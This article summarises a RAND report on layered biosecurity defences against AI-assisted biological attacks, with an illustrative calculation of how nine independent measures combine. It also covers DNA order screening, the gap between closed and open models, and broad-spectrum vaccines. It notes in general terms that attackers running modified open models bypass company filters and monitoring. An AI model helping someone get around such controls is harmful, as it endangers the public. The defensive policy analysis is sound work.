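*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) proposes a biosecurity plan that doesn't depend on any one control. It concentrates on the worst cases, pandemics at least ten times as deadly as COVID-19, which would mean roughly 70 million deaths or more based on the 7 million confirmed COVID-19 deaths. Steph Guerra, the lead author, points out that a natural pandemic has already reached that scale, with the 1918 influenza killing an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

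The RAND team divides the danger into three kinds. AI may make it easier to get a biological weapon, help someone get around the controls on materials, or help them design a weapon that doesn't exist in nature. The strategy responds to these with nine measures along the path from the first idea to an attack. Each is meant to detect, disrupt or deter an attacker, and Guerra explains that there are so many because an attacker might get past any one of them.

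Several weak measures can together stop most attackers if they work independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of nine measures has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping an attacker. About 13 per cent of attackers would get past all nine (0.8⁹). If AI made three of the measures useless, about 26 per cent would get past the remaining six, which is twice as many but still a minority. Real measures are less independent, because a state team's skill would probably help it get past several of them.

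The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds society's ability to resist and recover from harm as a last layer to the safeguards that AI companies use. Unlike filters and monitoring, this layer still works when an attacker runs a modified open model at home.

A delay of months can be long enough to improve controls on materials. For instance, the makers of DNA screening software had improved it before the Microsoft team published its finding about AI-redesigned toxins. Making screening compulsory takes much longer. If Toner was right that the buffer for known pathogens began in early 2025, the United States and Britain have had more than a year and a half, and neither has passed a law requiring every DNA seller to screen orders.

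New weapons are the hardest to prepare for, because no list will include them. Toner, who stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert, suggests stockpiling protective equipment, building better systems to detect outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Governments could buy masks within months, but broad vaccines have taken decades of research and don't yet exist for influenza. Even a vaccine against a single new virus takes time. In 2020, regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, even though governments spent billions to speed up the work. Closed models' measured lead over open ones is shorter than that, so a government that waits for a company to announce that its model can help design new pathogens will have started too late.
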